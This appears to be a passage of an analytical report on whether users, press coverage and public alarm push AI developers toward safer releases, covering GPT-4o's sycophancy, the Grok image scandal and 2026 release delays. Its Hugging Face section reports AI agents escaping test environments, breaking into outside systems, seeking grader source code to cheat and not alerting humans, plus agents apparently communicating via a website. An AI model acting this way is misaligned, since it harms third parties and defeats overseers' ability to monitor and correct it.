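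The reversal was incomplete because the restored version, from late March, was flattering too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. We can't tell from these cases how many crises a less flattering model would have prevented.

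The users who rewarded the flaw with a thumbs-up may not have been the ones who complained about it in public. The complaints on social media came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and most of the others may have liked the new version. The same person could also have done both, because a thumbs-up rates a single answer, and praise that is pleasant in one answer can be irritating in twenty. OpenAI has not said that retention fell during those few days. It withdrew a version that had won its popularity test, so at that point something other than the test mattered more to it.

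### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI published two explanations within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In it, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose between several default personalities. Only the second, longer explanation, published on 2 May, mentioned the testers' doubts.

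In that second account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and, for some releases, an early trial for volunteers. More importantly, it promised that expert judgement about problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch, even if the model proved popular in A/B tests. OpenAI set this rule for itself, and outsiders could check it only if the company disclosed a popular version that it had held back.

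### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. That October, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But many users disliked GPT-5. They called it cold, and some felt they had lost a friend.

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within 24 hours because of overwhelming requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored the model only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes. This is unusually good evidence that a reaction changed a decision, because the reversal was fast and specific and OpenAI (2026) itself gives the feedback as the reason. The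 protest probably worked so quickly because the protesters could cancel their subscriptions and OpenAI could easily switch back on a model that had been running the day before.

It's harder to say what these users were rewarding. OpenAI says they wanted time to move their creative work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. A warm model can still tell a user that a plan is bad, so users who want warmth don't necessarily want flattery. OpenAI has tried to separate warmth from flattery. It says the feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose styles such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm.

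In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees, report that he said the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This shows managers treating a safer model's lack of appeal as a commercial emergency, but it doesn't prove that the safety improvements drove people away, since GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many respects.

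High usage doesn't prove that a chatbot is good for its users. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company pays attention to whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. But when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 981 people for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes.

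On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that its newer models had the qualities people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI removed the model anyway.

The 0.1% figure understates the demand. Fortune (2026) put it at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, but ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by then, so the true number was probably several times higher. Free users also couldn't choose GPT-4o. If 5% of users had paid subscriptions, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. They were still a small minority, and unlike users in August 2025, they had two weeks' notice and a warmer replacement. In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to work on "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses", so user complaints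 were still putting pressure on some of its safeguards.

### Do people prefer models that flatter them?

The GPT-4o episode can't show how much users value flattery, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Experiments can vary flattery while keeping the underlying model the same, but their results depend heavily on what researchers compare the flattering model with.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined a dispute in which readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also said they trusted the supportive model more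 and were 13% more likely to use it again. But the supportive replies made them 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

These experiments compared flattery with disapproval, so they show that people prefer support to criticism. This is a weaker finding than a preference for flattery over impartial advice. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as support.

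Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot by having a second model remove any validating language from its answers. In one of their studies, 500 people described a personal problem and briefly discussed it with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which. When asked which one they wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the 33% expected if all three had been equally popular. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

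Their longest study casts doubt on OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction. It assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots, or to none, for three weeks. Users of the flattering chatbot found their conversations more helpful throughout, and felt more understood by it as the weeks went on. A developer that had waited three weeks for its satisfaction data would still have picked the flattering version. But those users became less satisfied with other people, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral chatbot. The difference is small, but a developer's A/B test wouldn't normally measure satisfaction with other people.

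People don't seem to want ever more flattery, though. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one OpenAI model four different sets of instructions. They measured how often each version still gave the right answer after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Separately, 200 people discussed topics such as the four-day week with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales:

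| Instructions to the model | Right answers after repeated challenges | Satisfaction, compared with the accuracy-first version |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | – |
| None (ordinary model) | 59.6% | 0.64 points higher |
| Flatter mildly | 44.7% | 0.47 points higher |
| Flatter strongly | 8.7% | 0.52 points higher |

People were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with any of the other three, and they trusted it less than the ordinary model. But the two flattering versions did no better than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated opinions 72% of the time on one standard test. Naveed and Fain caution that people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone rather than its independence. The ratings also come from discussions of opinion, which had no right answer, so participants never knowingly chose a less accurate model. Conversations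 with all four versions were about equally long, so people didn't use the lower-rated version less, at least within one sitting.

Extra flattery made people like a chatbot slightly less in the largest test of its effects. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make choices on topics such as investments and charitable giving, sometimes after consulting a chatbot. The chatbot came in an ordinary version and a more flattering one. Extra flattery lowered ratings of usefulness by 0.07 points and of enjoyment by 0.03 points, both on five-point scales. It also cut the share of people who wanted the same chatbot for a later task by 1.5 percentage points, from about 65%, though this drop is significant only at the 10% level. The researchers carried out some of these choices, so participants had a reason to answer honestly. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older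 GPT-4o raised the same share by 5.6 points, nearly four times the drop from extra flattery.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard questions to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model offered more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but the imbalance had not grown significantly since 2024. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found roughly the amount of flattery users like best. This explanation also fits Naveed and Fain's results. If it is right, user feedback gives developers little reason to make their models more flattering, but still penalises a developer that removes the flattery.

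Researchers disagree about how much the usual amount of flattery matters. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot, flattery included, made people's choices less extreme and their answers to factual tasks more accurate than no chatbot. Cheng and colleagues studied personal quarrels, where one-sided advice can do more harm and there is often no fact to check.

### What people say they want

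Surveys give a more flattering picture of users than their behaviour does. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale, in which people named truthfulness most often as a value they wanted from AI. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem, those asked about a chatbot placed much less importance on care and validation than those asked about a friend or relative. But the 500 people in the later study mostly chose the chatbot that made them feel understood.

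People may sincerely value honesty in general and still fail to notice its absence in a conversation about themselves. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) reports that participants considered flattering chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. Somebody who wants an unbiased model and judges bias this way will choose the flattering one, believing it to be unbiased.

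Users' preference for flattery is evidence against the idea that customers will reward safety work. Flattery mainly harms the users themselves, and they can see it. They have even less reason to notice or pay for safeguards that mainly protect other people. A survey in which people say they want safe AI is therefore weak evidence that they would switch to a safer product.

In none of these experiments do people have to pay for safety. Conlon and Schwardmann's comes closest, because participants could switch chatbots and some got what they chose. Researchers could adapt the design by offering two equally capable models, telling participants that independent testers had cleared only one, and varying the price. Customers wouldn't need a strong preference for the cleared model to make a delay profitable. In the earlier example of a six-week delay, the firm needed at least $200 million from customers,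 or a single payment of $4 from each of 50 million subscribers.

### What the Pentagon dispute can test

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance looks like a natural experiment in whether a company can win customers by acting on principle. The dispute gave ordinary people a simple reason to prefer one chatbot to another, which a safety framework rarely does.

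But it is a poor test of whether customers reward safety work. Anthropic's stand concerned who may use a model and for what, and didn't require the company to test a model for longer, strengthen its safeguards or delay a launch. A person who installed Claude because they trusted Anthropic's testing would look the same in the download figures as one who opposed surveillance or just disliked the administration. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask new customers why they chose Claude, and ideally check whether they could name anything Anthropic does to make its models safe.

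It is also easy to read too much into app-store rankings. They mainly reflect recent downloads relative to other apps, so a few days of curiosity can lift an app to the top without bringing it many regular users. People who cancel a competitor's subscription may also return a month later. Paid subscriptions six months after the event would be better evidence.

The money may be modest as well. Suppose 5% of people who install an app in protest subscribe at $20 a month. Each million installs would then bring in $12 million a year if nobody cancelled. If 15% cancelled each month, fewer than 19,000 of the 50,000 subscribers would remain after six months. Even $12 million is little to a frontier developer with tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue, although the developer might value the publicity and the help with recruitment.

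Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 offers a cleaner test of whether customers reward caution, because the company postponed the general release of some models explicitly for safety work. If they do, its subscriptions should hold steady or grow in the following months compared with those of similar developers. If customers mainly want the newest model, some should switch to whichever developer has it.

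### What business buyers choose by

A company can test several models on its own past cases and count the errors, so a pleasant manner should influence it less than it influences consumers. Naveed and Fain's second study is consistent with this. Flattery had increased approval in conversation, but the study found no detectable improvement in the work. Its 198 participants revised emails with help from one of the four versions, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they had used.

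Some choices made by the individuals in Conlon and Schwardmann's study resemble those of a business. Participants asked for a chatbot's help more often when a task was complex or had a correct answer, and they tended to want help with the tasks where they later found it useful. If companies behave similarly, they will reward the part of safety work that makes a model reliable, for example by reducing false statements and unauthorised actions.

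Business customers also value continuity, and developers accommodate them. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it kept the model available through its API, which other companies use to build products on its models. It was also retiring GPT-5 models from ChatGPT at the time, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that ChatGPT Enterprise customers got six more days with those. A company that has tested its software with one model has to test it again with the next, so a sudden withdrawal costs it money even if the new model is better.

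This gives business customers influence over safety, whatever they think about it. They have reason to resist both a hasty launch that might break their products and the quick withdrawal of a model that turns out to be harmful. OpenAI could undo the April 2025 update in a day partly because it had been live for less than a week, so few companies had probably built anything on it.

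## When do press coverage and public alarm change a release?

People who never use a model can affect its release by getting journalists and governments to act. They have got results faster when anyone could see the harm than when only the developer could measure the danger. Microsoft limited the length of Bing Chat's conversations ten days after its launch in February 2023, because the chatbot had insulted and threatened users. Google stopped Gemini from drawing people in February 2024, soon after users shared its historically inaccurate pictures.

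### The Grok image scandal

On 29 December 2025, according to the news site Newswav, Musk's social network X gave its users a feature for altering real photos with Grok, xAI's chatbot. A user could ask Grok to "put her in a bikini", and Grok's account would post the result publicly. Many people used it to undress women and children in photos. Musk joined in at first, reposting pictures of himself and others in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

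The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted 4.4 million images made by Grok in nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 Grok images as sexualised, which implies about 3 million of the 4.6 million that Grok made in about 11 days. The second estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children and covers more days.

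The center also estimated that 23,000 of the images sexualised children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. That figure corresponds to only about 100 pictures in the sample, so with sampling error alone, the true number could be roughly 18,000 to 28,000.

The company restricted the feature in two steps:

| Date | Days since launch | Event |
|---|---|---|
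| 5 January 2026 | 7 | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacts X and gives it until 9 January to explain itself |
| 9 January | 11 | xAI limits image generation to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | 14 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | 16 | X announces a block on editing photos of real people into revealing clothing |
| 22 January | 24 | The Times and the center publish their estimates |

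The widely cited figures came out eight days after the main restriction, so they can't have caused it. Journalists didn't need them, because anyone on X could see the images. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that by 9 January researchers had already found Grok producing thousands of these images an hour.

The effect of the press is harder to separate from that of regulators. The first restriction came on the day of Ofcom's deadline, and the second came two days after the formal investigation began. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that X met the deadline. Musk publicly accused Britain of wanting an excuse for censorship, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026).

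The terms of the second restriction suggest that the law mattered. X said the block on editing photos applied to every user, including subscribers. But X stopped people from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to a statement quoted by DW. A company responding only to embarrassment would have little reason to limit the block to those places.

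xAI had first limited the feature to subscribers, presenting this as a way to stop anonymous abuse. People are probably more careful when a company has their payment details. But it was a strange first step, because it also gave anyone who still wanted to undress strangers in images a reason to subscribe.

The restrictions had gaps as well. On 22 January Engadget noted reports that the separate Grok app was still undressing people in images. Reuters found that Grok kept making sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). British law didn't allow Ofcom to investigate how people created images in the separate app, but Ofcom says the company restricted image creation there too after the regulator raised the issue. Further limits on pornography followed for users in Britain. Informal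 pressure thus led to changes beyond the regulator's legal powers, though some of them apply only in Britain.

Penalties have come much more slowly than the restrictions. In October 2026 Ofcom still hadn't decided whether X had broken the law. If it decides that X did, it could fine the company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the European Commission's investigation was also still open in December. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual reports on the risks of its service without assessing Grok in any of them. Internal documents indicate that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

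The outrage did produce a new law. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). On the first day, a German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU (UA.News, *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*). Their operators have no well-known brand to protect, so bad publicity hurts them less than it hurts X.

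There is little sign that the scandal cost xAI money. One outside estimate gave Grok 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025, but nearly all of that quarter came before the scandal, so the estimate doesn't show whether users left. The scandal may also have attracted some users. Vergnolle cites a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value.

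On 6 January, with the images still spreading, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion in a round that Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* also mentions. Investors had presumably agreed to most of it before the scandal. But SpaceX then bought xAI and raised $85 billion when it listed its shares in June, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). Buyers of those shares were mostly paying for rockets and satellites, so they may not have cared much about Grok.

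### From the Hugging Face breach to a call for slower development

The alarm of summer 2026 was about AI behavior that the public couldn't check for itself. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face. No one was hurt and the economic damage was small, but the agents' behavior frightened researchers. Outsiders could learn about that behavior only from OpenAI or from people it had given access.

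OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. NPR reports that investigations by OpenAI and the two organizations described more than 1,000 agents escaping their test environments over several months. One agent led the attack on Hugging Face, and about 700 others followed. At most six considered alerting a human, and none did. OpenAI first indicated that the agents were trying to cheat on a test. The outside researchers found that the agents already knew how to cheat, and that most of those in the attack were trying to get the source code of the software that would grade them.

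In August OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model. Days before it announced a pause in some of that work, Anthropic had said that its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Within weeks Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slowdown across the industry. Most of the public events fell in a single fortnight:

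- **8 September:** Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".
- **10 September:** US Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation of OpenAI, on top of the states' existing ones.
- **11 September:** Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026. The magazine published the interview the next day.
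- **12 September:** Amodei published his essay, and Altman and Musk endorsed it within hours.
- **22 September:** Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

Coxon's resignation probably had more influence on when Amodei and Altman spoke, and on how many people listened, than on what they thought. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two other reasons for changing his mind: the faster progress since the summer, as AI increasingly helps to build its successors, and the Hugging Face breach. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks.

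Amodei's plan has three steps: every developer admits outside evaluators, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and those countries' governments seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so the essay didn't oblige Anthropic to postpone any model.

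Amodei opposes a slowdown that would let China catch up and supports tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic therefore still had a reason, under the position in the essay, to keep going if others did.

Musk endorsed Amodei's position, saying "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would be close to the opposite of what Amodei proposed, because developers would go on building stronger models and using them internally while outsiders would know less about what the models could do.

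### What the companies did afterwards

Anthropic and OpenAI made the same promise on 12 September, but what they did over the next two and a half months differed:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Outside evaluators with access like that of employees | The same |
| Later safety measures | Outside tests of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release; on 30 November, a delay to its next training run and to some general releases | Agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, on narrower terms than Altman had promised |
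| New releases | Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September | GPT-6 Astra later in September |
| Stock-market listing | Went ahead on 19 November | Postponed to 2027 |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) presents the model as the company's first release since the call for pacing. Anthropic had released its previous top models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a few weeks before Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026). So the public alarm didn't noticeably lengthen the gap between launches.

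Whether the release contradicted the essay depends on what the essay asked for. Anthropic says the new model does most work about as well as Fable 5.1, so it was a smaller step in capability than a new top model usually is. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* reports that the new model came with the same safeguards as Fable 5.1, which are stricter than those on its predecessor, Opus 5. Two outside organisations, METR and Frontier Design, had tested it.

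But Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work, and Anthropic raised its subscribers' usage limits on the same day. Amodei worried mainly that AI is speeding up its own development. A cheaper model that is very good at writing software speeds it up further, even if the model sets few records.

Anthropic must have finished most of Opus 5.5's training before Amodei published the essay, so holding the model back would have delayed its release rather than its training. The next training run was the first real test of the essay's argument, and Anthropic postponed it in November.

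### Why OpenAI postponed its listing

Altman told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be unwise for OpenAI to go public now. Ma reports that Altman was happy to wait to do what safety required. Altman also said OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

But the delay was mostly settled before the alarm. On 8 June OpenAI said it had filed draft listing documents but that a listing "may be a while". Later that month, The New York Times reported that the company was leaning towards 2027, and that a top consideration was SpaceX's listing, after which SpaceX's shares jumped and then quickly tumbled. In August OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that it would be a public company in 2027, but left open an earlier date if business picked up. The Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised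 moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) adds that OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, so it had no urgent need for the money.

At most, September's alarm removed the small chance of a listing in 2026. Altman gave the interview the day before Amodei's essay appeared, so he wasn't responding to it. A company under investigation in more than 15 states would also have had trouble selling shares to the public, whether or not its chief executive was worried about safety.

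OpenAI postponed its listing but still put GPT-6 Astra on general release that same month. Staying private may make it easier for OpenAI to hold a model back later, because there would be no daily share price to fall in response. Anthropic faced the same public mood, made the same promise about evaluators and listed anyway.

### When researchers leave

Coxon's posts drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, partly because an employee knows things outsiders can't check and giving up a well-paid job suggests sincerity. Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares. Coxon left after four, and would have reached six months in early November, just before the listing.

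Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then agreed with him in public, so critics could quote a current employee as well as a former one. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent system, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He also said that current models pose no such threat and that the company was doing its best.

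Coxon told Axios that he worried about what the pressure to win would lead to, but that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He did not accuse the company of breaking its rules. His resignation is good evidence of what some researchers believe, but much weaker evidence of how Anthropic tests its models.

Resignations also hurt a developer directly. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it had not paused some of its work in August. By then the company had lost several people in senior safety or ethics roles, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, who had defended its testing in 2025.

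Freedman's argument is plausible but hard to test. Axios doesn't say why these people left, and nobody can know how many would have left without the pause. It would help to compare how often OpenAI's safety researchers resigned in the months before and after the pause with resignations at a developer that didn't pause. Even then, researchers' motives would be hard to establish, because someone might cite safety when leaving for a better-paid job, or leave over safety without saying so.

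Staff resignations over safety can also weaken caution, because the people most likely to resign are the ones who would otherwise argue internally for a delay. The developer may become less careful if a resignation doesn't lead to enough outside pressure to make up for losing that person.

### Does bad publicity discourage disclosure?

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach led to state investigations, a senator's inquiry and a lawsuit from California. Other developers will have noticed, and a company that expects a similar reaction has a reason to say nothing about an incident that outsiders might never find.

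Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a developer $100 million in legal fees and lost business, while being exposed by someone else would cost $300 million. Keeping quiet is then cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is below one in three. Developers have more reason to keep quiet when the press is harsher on companies that disclose incidents, and less when it is harsher on cover-ups. Outside evaluators who can publish their findings make exposure more likely.

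OpenAI appears to have kept quiet about two incidents in 2026. Starting in May, a group of agents that probably belonged to OpenAI used a German website as a message board. The researchers who uncovered this wrote that OpenAI appeared to know about it and never disclosed it, and the company didn't respond to NPR's questions. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government heard about it only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

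Neither case proves that OpenAI feared the coverage. A company may notice a breach late, take weeks to work out what happened, or follow legal advice to wait. American law also requires little disclosure. California makes developers report "critical" incidents, but NPR describes the threshold as high. Showing that publicity was the reason would require knowing when OpenAI's staff found each breach and what they said about disclosing it.

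OpenAI's disclosures about July's events are more suggestive. Agents broke into Hugging Face and part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI was more open about the Hugging Face break-in, which that company already knew about. It gave few details about the break-in at OpenAI itself and involved no outside investigators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, considers the OpenAI break-in much more worrying, because agents that control a developer's own systems could interfere with how it trains and monitors them.

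Public alarm can also bring out information. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine the Hugging Face breach, and their findings made the company look worse than its first account had. But the review was brief, and OpenAI limited the data it shared. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, semi-jokingly called it a "slop-vestigation" because the team had to rely so heavily on AI for the analysis.

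### Were the warnings marketing?

Some readers took Amodei's essay as advertising for Anthropic's share sale. A warning that AI may soon be able to take over the internet is also a claim to investors that the product is extremely powerful. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It was preparing its listing and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. A slowdown that applied equally to every company would preserve the leader's position.

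Those who replied also had commercial interests. International Business Times notes that Musk's companies rent data-centre capacity to Anthropic, so he had a financial reason to be friendly to it. The only step Anthropic promised to take on its own was admitting outside evaluators, which required little sacrifice.

Still, the essay would be an odd way to sell shares, since it raised the prospect of extinction and invited governments to restrict the company's main product. Amodei asked the US Senate for regulation in 2023, long before Anthropic had shares to sell to the public. Coxon, who wrote that the fear inside the companies "is not a marketing stunt", had given up his own stake in the listing. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, believes Amodei is mostly honest and argues that having investors to satisfy doesn't stop him from caring about other things.

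Both readings can be true, since an executive can sincerely believe a warning that also helps the company. Karpf's more useful objection is that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei says, the people who profit from it shouldn't decide how fast it advances. This objection applies whatever Amodei's motives are.

Costly decisions are better evidence of a company's sincerity than essays. The training delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November was costly because it postpones the models the company will need to stay ahead. But Anthropic announced it 11 days after its listing, when new shareholders had already paid for their shares. Announcing the delay in early November, before the shares were sold, would have put more money at risk and been harder to dismiss as marketing.

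## What has it cost developers to hold a model back?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each limited or postponed the release of a top model in 2026, and none has reported losing revenue as a result. All three kept other models on sale in the meantime. Anthropic's chief executive says the company gave up lead time over its rivals, which is harder to measure than sales.

### Release delays in 2026

| Model | What the developer delayed, and for how long | Stated reason | What stayed on sale | Revenue or market position |
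|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos (Anthropic) | General release, by up to four months. Anthropic had the model in February, gave it to selected partners in April and released a safer version in June | Cyber safeguards were too weak | Other Claude models, including Opus 4.7 | Run-rate revenue passed $47 billion in May; Amodei says Anthropic gave up much of a lead |
| Astra (OpenAI) | Release and some development. OpenAI slowed the model on 7 August and first released it on 3 September | Possible "Critical" hacking ability | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI told investors that growth sped up after the launch |
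| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | The whole release, planned for October. GPT-6.2 Astra took its place on 17 November | More deception and unauthorised actions in tests | GPT-6 Astra and several smaller models | No reported loss |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | General release, with no public date. Selected partners got the model on 30 September | Risk of misuse | Earlier Gemini models | Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November |
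| New frontier models (Anthropic) | General release, with no end date. Anthropic disclosed the pause on 30 November | Filters against misuse were below standard | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Too early to tell |

Several of these delays have no clear length. OpenAI had not announced a date for Astra when it slowed the model, so the time it lost may be more or less than the 27 days between the two announcements. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says only that OpenAI had planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October, so the replacement came between 17 and 47 days late. Google never gave an earlier date for Argon. Its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that releasing such a model safely "requires a phased approach", according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*, so the restricted release may have been the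 first stage of the launch Google had always intended.

### Why a delay should cost money

Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that regular releases are an inherent part of staying at the frontier. Most of its customers pay by usage. A better model can do work that the last one couldn't, so customers use it more. A developer that skips a launch loses this extra usage, and its older model has to compete with its rivals' newest models.

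According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, Anthropic also warned in its listing document that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so the warning shows that Anthropic considers these effects possible but doesn't show how large they would be.

Anthropic's growth gives some idea of how much revenue a delay could cost. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) put the company's annualised revenue at nearly $4.5 billion in July 2025. By May 2026 the company was reporting more than $47 billion (eido-askayo, *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, 2026), which implies growth of about 26% a month. If a delay set all of that growth back by one month, revenue would be about a fifth lower at any given time, or nearly $10 billion a year at May's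 level. Holding back one model while selling the others should cost much less.

Existing customers partly protect a developer during a short delay. PitchBook (2026) estimated that businesses supply 80% of Anthropic's revenue, that more than 1,000 of them have contracts worth over $1 million a year, and that existing customers spend 40% to 70% more each year. Few existing customers would leave because a launch was two months late. But even with 70% growth, the $4.5 billion of July 2025 would have become less than $8 billion a year later, so most of the $47 billion must have come from newer customers. A company choosing its first AI supplier is more likely to compare the models on sale that week.

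### Did Anthropic give up a lead on Mythos?

On 21 October 2026, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. He was replying to a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, so he had a reason to make the sacrifices sound large. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, he wrote of Mythos that "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

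Anthropic's revenue figures show no sign that holding back Mythos reduced its revenue. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives reported revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026, an annual pace of about $19 billion. That implies revenue grew by roughly 23% a month between July 2025 and mid-February. From then until May, while ordinary customers couldn't use Mythos, it grew by roughly 35% a month.

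These figures come from different sources that may define revenue differently, which could account for part of the apparent acceleration. They also can't show how fast Anthropic would have grown with Mythos on sale. The restriction may even have helped, if news of a model too dangerous to sell drew customers to Anthropic's other models. Still, if the hold cost Anthropic sales, the loss was too small to stop growth from speeding up.

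Amodei was talking about a lead, though, and a company can lose a lead while its sales are rising. How much Anthropic lost depends on how long rivals would have needed to catch up:

- **In general ability, the lead was probably short.** Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, cites an analysis by the technologist Ramez Naam, who combined many tests and found that Mythos moved Claude from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead. (The researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes that the comparison means much.) OpenAI had a newer frontier model, GPT-5.5, by 7 May. If that was enough to catch up, the whole lead was gone before Mythos' general release.
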